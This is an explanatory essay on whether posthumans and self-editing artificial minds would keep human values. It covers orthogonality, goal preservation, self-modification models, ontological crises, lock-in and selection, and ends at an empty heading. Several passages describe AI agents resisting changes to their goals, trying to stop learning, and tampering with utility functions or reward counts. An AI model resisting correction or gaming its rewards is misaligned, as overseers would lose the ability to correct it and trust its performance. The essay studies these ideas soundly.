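# Would posthuman beings keep human aesthetic, emotional and moral values?

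## What is a posthuman, and what would it mean to keep human values?

A posthuman is a hypothetical being whose basic capacities go far beyond those of any human alive today. It might be a person whom medicine and engineering have altered step by step, a copy of a human mind running on a computer, or an artificial mind that never had a human body. Philosophers have long argued about whether such beings are possible and whether anyone should want to become one. Part of that argument is whether posthumans would still love, enjoy, admire and condemn in ways that humans recognise.

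The question is older than the electronic computer. In *Last and First Men*, Olaf Stapledon (1930) imagined a long succession of human species with different minds, and warned in his preface that many cherished ideals "would seem puerile to more developed minds".

### Who counts as posthuman

*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2008), defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general central capacity that greatly exceeds what any current human could reach without new technology. This is one of the most widely used definitions. Bostrom lists three general central capacities. Healthspan is the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive in body and mind. Cognition covers memory, reasoning and attention, and special faculties such as appreciating music, humour, stories and mathematics. Emotion is the capacity to enjoy life and to respond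 with fitting feelings to situations and other people. He does not claim that the list is complete or that its items are sharply distinct.

A being needs only one posthuman capacity to count as posthuman. A woman with an ordinary mind who stayed as vigorous at 300 as she was at 30 would count, but Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122, does not, because her vigour declined. The 300-year-old's case raises few puzzles about values beyond those of a very long life. More arise when the posthuman capacity is cognitive or emotional.

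Emotional enhancement is harder to define than a longer healthspan, which can be measured in years, because there is no neutral scale for feelings. Bostrom says that emotional enhancement makes a character "more excellent", but he concedes that people's verdicts will depend on their normative beliefs. Readers would disagree, for example, about whether a being that had engineered away its capacity for grief was emotionally posthuman or damaged, and the definition alone cannot settle the disagreement.

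David Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, objects to making improvement part of the definition of a posthuman. He argues that descendants of current humans could cease to be human through a history of technical alteration, whether or not it improved them. He counts uploaded minds, artificial intelligences and synthetic organisms as possible descendants. In his view, they become posthuman by breaking away from the network of people, languages, cities and machines that humans depend on and maintain.

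Roden also points out that such descendants might lose capacities as well as gain them. He imagines beings who stop using language because they think together in a rich, wordless shared medium. They might then lose propositional attitudes, which are states like believing that snow is white or wanting a certain candidate to win. This would be a deeper loss than a change of taste, because it is hard to say what keeping or dropping a human value would mean for a being that no longer wants anything *to be the case*.

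In literary and cultural theory, "posthuman" often refers instead to a change in how people conceive of themselves. Bostrom (2003) rejects that usage in an FAQ published by the World Transhumanist Association. (Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome basic human limits.) He says that becoming posthuman would require radical changes to brains and bodies, not just a new theory of the self. He adds that humans could still exist alongside posthumans. A *successor*, by contrast, is any being that descends from humanity by biology, copying, design or training and takes its place.

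Bostrom's definition is more useful for a question about values because it picks out beings whose greater powers might change what they care about. Roden's warning about losses still applies to this definition.

### What each route hands down

The FAQ names three ways posthumans could arise: gradually augmenting biological humans, enhancing uploads, and building wholly synthetic minds. These routes differ greatly in what they pass on from humans.

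An augmented human still has a body and a brain. Genetic engineering, drugs, neural interfaces and anti-ageing therapies might alter both, but hunger, hormones and sexual attraction remain until somebody changes them. Her values also remain by default, although new abilities can disturb old attachments. For example, someone who learns to see through a flatterer may stop enjoying his company.

An upload is a copy of a particular person's brain that runs on a computer. As Bostrom describes it, engineers would scan the connections among the person's neurons, record how strong and stable each connection is, and perhaps record hormone and neurotransmitter levels. They would combine this map with working models of each type of neuron, run the result on a powerful computer, and connect it to the physical world or a virtual one. Alternatively, they could replace the neurons one at a time.

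Bostrom reports a widely accepted view that a person survives uploading if the copy preserves information patterns such as memories, values, attitudes and emotional dispositions, and if earlier stages of the person help cause the later ones. A faithful upload therefore starts with its original's values, almost by definition. How much detail fidelity requires is unknown. A scan that captured the brain's wiring but not its chemistry might conceivably produce someone who remembers loving her brother but feels very little about him. The upload's values could also later change, since Bostrom expects radical cognitive enhancement to be easier in an upload than in living tissue.

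An artificial mind does not start out as a human mind, so it has at most the values that design and training gave it. These could resemble human concerns closely, partly or not at all. We therefore have to explain how an artificial mind would have acquired human values, whereas an augmented human or an upload starts with them, and we have to explain what would remove them.

### What counts as a value

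To value something here means to be disposed to want it, protect it and mind its loss. A *terminal* value is something wanted for its own sake, while an *instrumental* value is something wanted because it helps to get something else. The simplest test is to imagine that the thing brought no further benefits and ask whether you would still want it.

Bostrom makes a related distinction, using health and money as examples. Calling them good means that they normally improve a life, which does not imply that they are valuable in themselves. Either can sometimes make a life worse. Money can get its owner robbed and murdered, and unbroken health can deprive a mediocre novelist of the short illness that would have made the book a masterpiece.

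The distinction matters because beings with greater powers would no longer need many of the things humans value as means. If posthumans stopped caring about money, that would not be evidence that they had lost a human value in any serious sense. People can also value something both as a means and for its own sake, and its terminal value may then remain after it stops being useful. The Fifth Men, a telepathic species in Stapledon's novel, have no practical need for speech but keep speaking because they prize it as a medium of art.

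The question concerns three kinds of terminal value. A being has *aesthetic* values if it cares how things look, sound or fit together, apart from their usefulness. It has *emotional* values if it cares about having certain feelings and about the people and things those feelings are for. For example, a father wants to love his daughter, and would not think it just as good to look after her welfare efficiently while feeling nothing. A being has *moral* values if it cares what happens to others for their own sake and considers some acts wrong even when it would benefit from them. These kinds of value overlap, and grief at a funeral can involve all three.

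### Three senses of keeping a value

In the strictest sense, keeping a value means continuing to value *the same objects*, such as a particular sonata, brother or stretch of coast. Few people keep their aesthetic values this strictly even between the ages of ten and thirty, and nobody calls that a catastrophe. But the strict sense seems right for love. If a mother stopped loving her son and loved an equally charming boy instead, she would not have kept her love in any sense her son would care about.

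In a looser sense, a posthuman keeps human values if it values the same kind of thing in new objects. This sense is hard to apply because a kind can be described more or less broadly. A taste for string quartets can also be described as a taste for music, for patterned sound, or for whatever repays attention. Under the broadest description, any creature that finds anything absorbing has kept human aesthetic values, and the claim becomes empty. A reasonable check is to ask what the earlier being got from the old objects and whether the later being gets the same thing from the new ones.

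The third sense allows the kind itself to change. A being keeps its values in this sense if it reaches new ones by *endorsed change*, meaning change that the earlier being would approve if it knew more and thought longer. *Transhumanist Values* (Bostrom, 2003) relies on a theory of this type from the philosopher David Lewis, in which your values are all the things, and only the things, that you would want to want after becoming perfectly acquainted with them and thinking as clearly as you can. Bostrom infers that some posthuman values may already be ours, though we don't recognise them because we lack the faculties to become acquainted with them, much as a chimpanzee cannot grasp human ambitions.

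*Value drift* is any change over time in what a being or a population ultimately values, whether or not anyone would approve. It includes endorsed change, as well as change caused by fashion, ageing, propaganda or brain injury. A population's values can drift even if none of its members change their minds. For example, uploads could multiply by copying themselves, and if those with no ear for music did so more often, the average upload would come to care less about music.

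Neither approval after the fact nor approval of each small step shows that the original person would endorse the result. A procedure that changes what someone wants may also make her delighted with the procedure, so her later approval proves little. Each version of a person may also welcome the next small change, even though the first version would be repelled by the hundredth.

Bostrom offers a list of conditions that bears on this, though he wrote it to answer a different worry, whether someone who became posthuman would still be the same person. The case for a yes is strongest, he argues, if

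- the process adds capacities without sacrificing old ones;
- it is gradual;
- the person freely and competently chooses each step;
- she can still exercise her old capacities from time to time;
- she retains her memories and many of her basic desires and dispositions;
- she retains many of her relationships;
- the whole fits the story she tells about her life.

A person can change her values and remain the same person, as a religious convert does. But a change that met every condition would also have a good claim to count as endorsed. The word "many" is the weak point, because a person might retain many of her desires at each of a hundred steps and have few of the original ones at the end.

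### The enhanced listener

Bostrom illustrates the change by asking the reader to imagine going through it. At first the gains stay within the human range. You feel stronger and think more clearly, and you take great joy in hearing layers of structure in music that you had missed before. You still enjoy gossip magazines, though in a different way, but you get more out of Proust. You feel a deeper warmth for the people you love, and you get angry only when anger is justified. You play the saxophone in a jazz band, and you and some new friends start a local group to help political prisoners.

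The story then moves to your 170th birthday. You and your contemporaries use a language, descended from English, to express thoughts and feelings that unaugmented humans could not have. You play a game that combines dance, humour and artistic expression with faculties nobody has today, and you work to reduce the suffering of wild animals. You still listen to music, and it is "to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak" (the bland recorded music played in lifts and shops).

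By the strict test of whether she still loves the same objects, this listener has probably not kept her love of music. If the comparison holds, Mozart now sounds to her roughly as lift music sounds to a lover of Mozart. She may be able to hear him as she used to now and then, as Bostrom's conditions would require, but she may not want to. Her attachments to people have changed as well. Early in the story, she gives up weekends in the pub talking about football with her old friends for company that discusses things of greater significance. Bostrom presents this as an improvement, though her old friends might disagree.

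She does much better on the same-kind test. In the early stages she delighted in structure that she could follow and feel, and the new music gives her more of it. The game is harder to classify. Whether it belongs with music, with dance or with nothing earlier depends on how broadly one defines the kind.

As for endorsement, Bostrom has arranged the story so that the answer is yes, with every stage more enjoyable than the last. Changing the route changes the verdict, even where the listener ends up just as happy:

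| What happens to the listener | Same objects? | Same kind? | Endorsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| She moves by chosen steps to the new music (Bostrom's case) | Mostly not | Yes | Yes, as he tells it |
| A company retunes her hearing in her sleep so that she adores its jingles | No | Yes | No |
| She tires of music and, after long and clear thought, takes up an art for a magnetic sense | No | Only on a broad description | Yes |
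| A faulty upgrade ties her for ever to the forty records she owned at thirty | Yes | Yes | No |

The last row shows that an upgrade can keep a person's tastes the same and still fail to preserve her values. The faulty upgrade preserves every record she loved but destroys her wish to hear something new, which was also one of her values.

Endorsement looks like the best of these tests, but it has a serious problem. To judge the new music fairly, the earlier listener must be perfectly acquainted with it, which requires something like posthuman hearing. Once she has that hearing, it is no longer obvious whether the approval is hers or that of the being she was supposed to judge. Small steps ease the difficulty, because each requires only a little new acquaintance, but they also allow slow drift. Lewis's formula includes no limit on how much a person may change before her verdict stops counting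 as her own.

The vignette shows that a posthuman who keeps human values, in a generous sense, is conceivable. It is not evidence that real posthumans would keep them, and Bostrom claims only that some possible posthuman lives would be very good. His listener changes slowly, by choice and among friends, and never seems to need to rewrite her desires or outcompete anyone. This leaves open whether a being that could redesign its own mind would keep its old values, and whether competition would let it. Love of music might also be a poor guide to other values, so we need to ask separately which human emotions a far more capable mind would still have, what it would find beautiful, and whether better reasoning would lead it to a morality that humans could recognise. Bostrom suspects that there are also emotions no human brain can produce. Researchers can already examine what AI systems have learned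 from human writing, but it is unclear how much anyone could learn about the inner life of a mind far beyond ours. It is also unclear whether the loss of human values would be bad, given Bostrom's view that becoming posthuman could be very good for us.

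## Would posthumans keep their values once they could redesign their own minds?

People today can alter their own minds only slowly and crudely, through study, habit, therapy or drugs. An upload or an artificial mind could in principle read and rewrite its own code, and an augmented human might gain a similar power over her brain. Whether such beings would keep their values depends on whether they would want to and whether they could.

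### What greater intelligence leaves open

Greater intelligence may not by itself determine whether posthumans keep human values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposes the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is what the previous section called a terminal value. The thesis gives a reason to doubt both that wiser beings would grow kinder and that they would outgrow love and music, as some people expect.

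Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. This skill helps an agent achieve whatever goals it has. He imagines an artificial mind whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. If it became more intelligent, it would count better, but its improved methods would give it no reason to care about anything else.

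Bostrom's thesis resembles David Hume's view that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, but it does not depend on that view. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be highly intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* makes the same comparison and points out that Bostrom's claim is narrower, since it concerns efficiency in reaching goals, not reason or morality as a whole.

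Bostrom uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show that the thesis covers intelligence but not rationality. A man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit considers this preference irrational, and Bostrom takes no stand on whether he is right. The man could still be superb at planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. A fully rational being might have to share certain values, as some moral realists believe, but that would not contradict a thesis about intelligence alone.

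Intelligence and goals can't be combined entirely freely, though the limits are weak. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a highly intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, and Bostrom does not infer from it that engineers could easily give a powerful AI any goal they liked. He thinks it would probably be easier to build one that cares only about the digits of pi than one with humanlike values. Nor does he think that goals are unpredictable. An upload, for example, might keep some of its original's motives even after enhancement made it superintelligent.

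The thesis therefore supports neither expectation about posthumans. Better planning would not by itself make a woman love her brother less, even if she became a thousand times more intelligent, and it would not make an artificial mind care about people if it didn't already. If human values persist or disappear, something else must explain it.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro proposed one such explanation in a 2008 talk, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009). He argues that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would try to preserve its goals. He describes a goal by a *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is. Suppose a malicious arsonist persuades an agent that loves books to adopt the goal of burning them. Its future self would then work against what it now wants, so an agent that can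 foresee this has a reason to refuse the change. Bostrom calls this tendency goal-content integrity or, more plainly, it can be called *goal preservation*.

For example, an upload who values only friendships might consider an edit that would replace this value with a love of solving puzzles. If she keeps her present goal, she expects to have 100 friendships over her life. If she makes the edit, she expects to have only the 10 formed before it, but to solve 1,000 puzzles.

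| Her choice | Friendships | Puzzles solved | Score by her present goal | Score by the new goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her goal | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Make the edit | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |

She has to choose before the edit, when she cares only about friendships, so she compares 100 friendships with 10 and keeps her goal. Her edited self would be very pleased with the 1,000 puzzles, but that pleasure affects her decision only if she already cares whether her future self is pleased. If she cared about that as well as friendships, she might choose the edit.

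The argument does not apply to instrumental values. If the upload cared about parties only because they kept her friendships alive, and she learned that letters did this better, she would willingly stop caring about parties. An agent that protects its final goals will still often revise its other aims.

*Instrumental rationality* means taking suitable means to one's ends, and some philosophers deny that it requires preserving one's goals. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent who abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to its goals. The upload is still pursuing friendship before the change, and afterwards she has no duty of consistency to pursue it because it is no longer her goal. She therefore does not seem to be irrational at any point.

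This objection is stronger against a claim about what reason requires than against a prediction of what agents will do. The upload decides while friendship is still her goal, so she will reject the edit if she picks the option that best serves that goal. But the prediction does not apply to an agent whose goals change without any decision, or to one who does not compare its options by how well they serve its goals.

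### Scoring the future by present or future goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out the conditions under which an agent would preserve its goals. At each step in their model, the agent chooses an action in the world and the utility function its next self will have, which can be the old function or any other. Each step has a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the utility of all future steps, giving later steps less weight. A discount factor γ (gamma), which is less than 1, sets how quickly that weight falls.

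Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether it uses the bug depends on how it evaluates the future, and they distinguish three ways it could do so.

A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. If $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to step $k$, and $u_k$ is the function the agent holds at that step, it tries to maximise the expected value of

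$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}u_{k+1}(h_k).$$

A *realistic* agent scores every future step with the function it has now. It also takes into account that its edited self will act differently. It tries to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-1}u_1(h_k).$$

An *ignorant* agent also uses its present function, but it predicts its own future behaviour as if no edit could change how it acts.

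Some invented numbers show the difference. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose that honest chess earns an average of 0.6 per step. The total is then 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6. A function that always returns 1 gives a total of 10, the highest possible. Suppose also that an agent with this new function no longer minds losing, so it plays carelessly and would earn only 0.1 per step by the old function. Its total by the old function would then be 1.

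| Agent | Value it sees in keeping its goal | Value it sees in the edit | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Makes the edit |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Has no preference, so may make the edit by accident |
| Realistic | 6 | 1 | Keeps its goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each type. Their theorem about realistic agents is the formal version of Omohundro's argument. If such an agent starts out choosing optimally, every later version it actually turns itself into will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. It may still rewrite itself to run faster, but it will not make a change that would make it lose games. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had already shown in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent would leave its utility function alone if it modified itself only when doing so brought a strict gain. Everitt and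 colleagues show that a realistic agent is safe even without that requirement.

They admit that it is "nearly tautological" that realistic agents do well by their original goals, because that is what such agents try to do. Their theorems are still useful because they identify two conditions for goal preservation. The agent must foresee how an edit would change its behaviour, and it must judge the result by its present goals. The model assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification does, which a mind editing something as complicated as a brain would rarely know. The theorem also does not rule out that the chess agent would leave its goal alone but tamper with the chess program to receive rewards for games it has not won.

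### Would a self-editing mind end up doing nothing?

Menezes (2016) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*. He argues that any designed mind intelligent enough to edit its own utility function will set it to the highest possible value and then stop acting. On this view, a posthuman mind that was designed rather than evolved would lose all its concerns, including every human value.

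Menezes's example is a sliding puzzle with eight numbered tiles in a grid of nine cells. The solver's utility is 100 minus the number of moves once the tiles are in order, and minus the number of moves until then. The solver needs two moves from the starting position, so the best available score is 98. Menezes then lets the solver replace its utility function with one that returns infinity for every position. Infinity beats any score the solver could get by arranging tiles, so it has no reason to move another one. He adds that engineers cannot prevent this by protecting the function, because a superintelligence could by definition get past any barrier humans devised.

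But the edit is optimal only when judged by the function it installs. By the original function, a solver that spends one step on the edit and leaves the tiles in disorder scores −1, when it could have scored 98. Menezes describes what Everitt and colleagues call a hedonistic agent. A realistic agent would see the same option and reject it, so it needs no barrier against the edit. A father who loves his daughter likewise doesn't have to lock away a drug that would make him content whether or not she was alive, because he wouldn't want to take it.

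Menezes's argument does identify a danger for minds built in the hedonistic way. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents that optimise their momentary utility at each step, as reinforcement learning agents do, have an incentive to self-modify. Omohundro makes the same point with a chess robot that keeps an internal count of games won. If its goal is to make the count as high as possible, it can raise the count without playing chess, but a false count is worthless to it if its goal is to win actual games.

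Some human values concern the world, and others partly concern our own feelings. Someone who wants her friends to flourish would not get what she wants from an edit to her mind that only made her believe they were flourishing, but someone who mainly wants to feel calm would get it from an edit that made her calm in all circumstances. Most people have both kinds of value, so a posthuman with a human mixture of values could have good reason to edit some of her feelings and leave others alone.

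A mind that does take the hedonistic option could do something worse than become inert. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that cares only about surviving so that it can keep enjoying its perfect score.

### Reasons to change a goal on purpose

Both Omohundro and Bostrom list exceptions to goal preservation. Omohundro's three are fairly odd. An agent might have a goal about its own stored utility function, such as wanting that function to have the value zero. It might delete a part of the function that it never expects to use, if storing that part takes a lot of resources. Or it might serve its existing goals by adding a desire for revenge against anyone who harms it and showing this to its rivals, so that they leave it alone.

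Bostrom also gives social reasons for an agent to change its final goals. If others can inspect an agent's goals, they may refuse to deal with one that would break its promises whenever it benefited from doing so. The agent could respond by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting them verify the change. Humans cannot do this, since we can only infer one another's motives from words and conduct. Posthumans who could read each other's minds might have a strong incentive to become honest, or at least loyal to the partners they most needed. An agent may also want to adopt certain goals to please others who prefer that it have them.

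Weakness can have the same effect. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a very poor system might accept payment to make promoting a marketer's products one of its own goals, and a defeated military system would rather be modified in a way that preserved some of its goals than be destroyed. Here too the agent judges by its present goals, and a partial loss is the best it can get. An upload who depended on a company for her computing power could face such an offer, and she might accept it without endorsing the result.

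Bostrom's remaining exception, and the one most relevant to humans, is that an agent may have a final goal about which goals to have. For example, a person may want to become someone who is moved by compassion, and changing her goals would be part of achieving that.

### Why humans fit the model badly

The upload in our example valued only friendships and knew it. Actual people have many values and are often mistaken about them. A man may believe that he works only for money, then retire and discover that he misses his colleagues more than his salary. His beliefs about his values have changed, though he may have had the same values all along. Bostrom suggests that this kind of uncertainty is one reason people so often seem content to let their values drift. It would also make self-redesign risky. If the man had edited himself before retiring to care more about money and less about companionship,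 he would have damaged a value he did not know he had.

People also choose real changes to their values. Bostrom's example is someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, predicting that she will come to love it for its own sake. If she considered only what she enjoys now, such as quiet evenings and foreign travel, parenthood might seem a bad choice. Bostrom offers two explanations for why she might still choose it. She may already want to be the kind of person who loves somebody in that way, or she may want the experience and social role of a parent and accept a change in her values as part of it. Both explanations reconcile her choice with goal preservation by adding to her present goals, which makes it harder to predict what goal preservation would lead a person to do.

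A single function probably cannot represent a person's values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that living things acquired many separate mechanisms for distinguishing good from bad. Because these mechanisms evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different contexts, the paper concludes that they cannot be reduced to one utility function. Complexity alone would not prove this, since a function can be very complicated. The better reason is that people's preferences conflict, and which one prevails can depend on the situation. If so, a person has no single present goal by which to judge a change to their own mind.

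Omohundro thinks self-improving minds would get rid of such conflicts. He imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. She could drive in circles for ever, paying for petrol only to return to where she started, and a rival could exploit her. Bostrom is less sure that agents must remove every inconsistency. Writing about inconsistent beliefs, he points out that they do little harm to someone who rarely meets clever bookmakers or who refuses all bets, and that leaving them alone saves some effort. The same seems true of many inconsistent preferences.

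Removing a conflict between someone's values can change those values. A woman might love her own children far more than other people's and also believe that every child matters equally. She may live with this tension all her life, giving some money to charity and most of it to her family. If she rewrote her mind to be consistent, she might become coldly impartial, or she might stop caring about strangers. Each result preserves something she values now and destroys something else. She could not decide between them just by trying to preserve her current goals, and two copies of her who rewrote their minds on different days might choose differently.

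People also want to grow. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers want an agent's utility function to change as the agent learns, a realistic agent will try to make itself stop learning, because the values it would come to hold are mistakes when judged by its present function. Few people see their own future this way. A young woman who loves adventure novels usually hopes to come to love other books too, even ones that now bore her, and she doesn't regard that hope as a threat to her values.

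The model still fits her if we count the wish to learn what is worth loving among her terminal values. She will then protect her ability to learn and accept new tastes that come from it. But this makes goal preservation a much weaker guarantee that her original human values will last, because she could stay faithful to her wish to learn and, after many revisions, love nothing that she loves today.

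### When the world turns out to be different

An agent may want to keep a goal but find that the goal no longer makes sense when its ontology, or model of what exists, changes. Peter de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis* in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc imagines an agent that knows only classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic and may not appear at all. Nobody has edited its goal, but the goal was about atoms, so the agent has to work out what it should care about in the new model.

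De Blanc proposes translating the new model into the old one and then applying the old goal. His test case is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. His program looked for a mapping between the two models that made their predictions agree as closely as possible, both about the result of every move and about what the agent would see.

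The program found solutions of varying quality, and de Blanc reports the best from ten runs. That solution matched each end of the long corridor with the same end of the short one, and split the new middle position about evenly between the two old middle positions. When de Blanc applied the old goal through this mapping, only the right-hand end had any value, as most people would expect.

The method works here because the two corridors have nearly the same structure. De Blanc describes it as ad hoc, limited to models with a finite number of states, and too slow for large ones. He also points out that humans face ontological crises and suggests studying how we resolve them.

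Human relationships could produce much harder cases. Suppose an upload values being faithful to her husband, who has made three copies of himself that have since led separate lives. Her concept of a husband allowed for at most one of him. She could be faithful to the copy she has seen most often, to all three, or to none, and her original value does not clearly favour any of these. The corridor had a right-hand end in both models, but her new situation may contain nothing that corresponds so neatly to what she cared about.

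Greater knowledge makes such crises more likely, so here intelligence affects values indirectly. Under the orthogonality thesis, a superintelligence could have almost any goal, but a goal stated in a simpler mind's terms may still lack a clear meaning for a better-informed one.

### Means and ends

Values can also change when someone comes to want a means to an end for its own sake. The familiar example is a miser who first saves money for security and later loves the money itself, even when hoarding it leaves him cold and hungry.

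Many human values may have begun in a similar way. Menezes lists hunger, loneliness, boredom, lust and the desire for status among the rough guides that evolved because they helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But a person seeks company for its own sake, not as a means to having grandchildren.

Self-redesign could repeat this within one lifetime. Suppose a posthuman doctor wants to cure diseases. She strengthens her curiosity because curious researchers make more discoveries. This works, so she strengthens it again. After many such edits, she may find a disease more interesting uncured than cured, because a cure would end the investigation. She had a good instrumental reason for each edit, but she wrongly assumed that her stronger curiosity would continue to serve her goal of curing diseases.

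The opposite mistake is to treat an end as only a means. An agent that preserves its goals keeps its terminal values but can discard instrumental ones once it has something better to replace them. A posthuman who made this mistake could therefore delete a terminal value in good faith. She might decide that people gossip only to keep track of whom to trust, install a more reliable way of judging character, and delete her interest in gossip. If she had also liked hearing about her friends' lives for its own sake, she would lose that too, and might not miss it afterwards.

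### How small errors add up

Even a mind that understood its values perfectly would have to copy them into each new version of itself. If each revision preserved 99% of those values and nothing restored the rest, about 37% of the original values would remain after 100 revisions (0.99^100). If each revision preserved 99.9%, about 90% would remain.

The better rate only delays the loss. After 1,000 revisions at 99.9%, the mind would again retain only about 37% of its values, and it would need a rate of 99.99% to retain 90%. A digital mind that revised itself every week would reach its hundredth revision in less than two years. These figures are illustrations, since values do not come in countable units and nobody has measured how well a mind would preserve them. Losses could also be uneven, since an error that removed the habit of checking for errors would do more harm than most.

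A mind that compares each version of itself only with the previous one will find a 99% match every time. If it has kept the first version, it can discover that 63% of the original is gone. But that comparison will also show deliberate improvements, which someone has to separate from the damage. If the latest version does this, it will judge by values that have already changed.

### Edits that remove the wish to undo them

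Emotions are especially risky to edit because people use them to decide whether an edit was a mistake. For example, someone who removes their capacity for regret will not regret doing so, even if it was a mistake.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Changing Emotions* explains why such edits would also be difficult to carry out. His main example is a man who wants to become a woman in mind as well as body for a week. The example assumes inborn differences between male and female brains, which one reader disputed at length, but the engineering problem would arise for any large change in a person's emotions. The change would involve billions of neurons rather than a single setting, and the intermediate stages would have to work as minds too, though evolution never tested them. The person's old memories would also depend on circuits that had since changed. To recall her past life from the inside, she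 would need a brain that could run both the old emotions and the new ones, which no human has ever had.

She might also not want to change back after the week. Yudkowsky asks why she should then follow her earlier self's wish to return. He considers emotions among the most dangerous things to alter: "Make the wrong shift, and you won't want to change back."

Yudkowsky does not conclude that we should keep our present emotions for ever, and he doubts that anyone wants to still be craving chocolate-chip cookies when the last sun goes cold. But he thinks that replacing emotions at random would probably make things worse on average, so there must be some way to tell good changes from bad ones. He ends the essay by asking what that is.

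R. Scott Bakker's short story "Crash Space" is based on the idea that emotions cannot regulate people's behavior if people have almost complete control over them. Guilt restrains us partly because we cannot switch it off. If a man could adjust his emotions at will, he might turn down his concern for the future a little to enjoy a reckless evening. He would then care less about the future, so he would see less reason not to turn his concern down again. He might never want to turn it back up.

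Goal preservation may not stop him at the first step, because people's priorities vary from hour to hour. A realistic agent who cared about his future would foresee the whole spiral and leave the control alone, but that evening the man doesn't have the values he has on most mornings. Ordinary biology limits the damage, because his mood passes and his concern for the future returns. Direct control over emotion would let what he values in one bad hour determine what he values from then on.

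Posthumans could protect their values by requiring a waiting period before any edit to their minds, or by making each edit expire unless an unedited copy of the person renewed it. These precautions would help only if people adopted them in advance and could not cancel them when they wanted an edit.

### Storing values exactly

Some kinds of loss are also much easier to prevent in digital minds. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to preserve detailed values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. *Lock-in* means that a set of values stays fixed for a very long time.

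They first argue that computers can copy information without lasting errors. Digital error correction detects and repairs damaged data, and an institution could store its values in many places so that no local disaster would destroy every copy. It could store whole minds as well as written principles. An uploaded founder, or an AI designed to hold the founder's values, could then judge situations that the written principles didn't cover. If error correction works as they expect, copying errors would not accumulate in the stored original.

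Finnveden and colleagues recognise that the values of a *working* mind might still drift, because it has to learn. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, and if the same is true of an artificial mind, new experiences could shift them. They therefore suggest ways to correct the drift:

- For an important decision, the institution could start up a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its verdict.
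- It could inform several copies in different ways and have them discuss the answer, so that the result did not depend on how anyone had presented the facts.
- It could return minds that did routine work to an earlier, well-tested state at frequent intervals.
- It could let many slightly different minds vote, which would cancel out random drift.

These methods address several of the problems above. An unedited copy would still want to undo a bad edit to emotion, and a comparison with the original would reveal many small changes at once. The methods are less effective against an ontological crisis. A copy of the founder from a thousand years earlier would know nothing of the world it had to judge. The institution would have to teach it a great deal, and what it learned might change its mind or leave it unsure how to apply its old values. Finnveden and colleagues say that a very conservative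 institution could avoid this by keeping its minds away from troubling questions. At the extreme, it could stop philosophy or even technological progress altogether, which would protect the stated values but frustrate the wish to grow.

The proposal also depends on somebody wanting to build such an institution, and on people learning how to give AI systems the values they intend, a problem that Finnveden and colleagues say nobody has yet solved. They argue that lock-in is feasible but don't claim that it is likely. Their methods would not favour human values in particular, because the same storage and checking would preserve a cruel ideology, or the goal of counting sand, as faithfully as love or a sense of beauty.

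Lasting for millions of years also requires power. In the case they analyse most closely, one institution faces no serious military or economic rival, so it can watch for threats and stop anyone from building a competitor. Without that dominance, minds that spent effort guarding their old values would have to share the world with minds that did not.

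## Would competition leave room for human values?

Imagine a computer network that runs ten uploads. Five love music and five have no interest in it. Copying is perfect, and nobody edits her own mind. The music lovers spend part of their earnings on concerts, so each can afford to leave two copies of herself at the end of each year, while each of the others can afford three. The share of music lovers falls from 50% to 40% in the first year and to below 2% after ten years.

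An equation that the geneticist George Price published in 1970 separates the two ways in which a population's average can change:

$$\Delta\bar z=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}+\frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

Here $z$ is a trait, set at 1 for a music lover and 0 for anyone else, and $w$ is the number of successors an individual leaves. A bar marks an average. The first term measures selection. The second measures how far successors differ from the individuals they came from, and perfect copying makes it zero. Among the ten uploads, the covariance of $w$ and $z$ is −0.25 and the average of $w$ is 2.5, so the average of $z$ falls by 0.1 in the first year. Error correction and stored originals can shrink only the second term.

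### Can we trust evolution?

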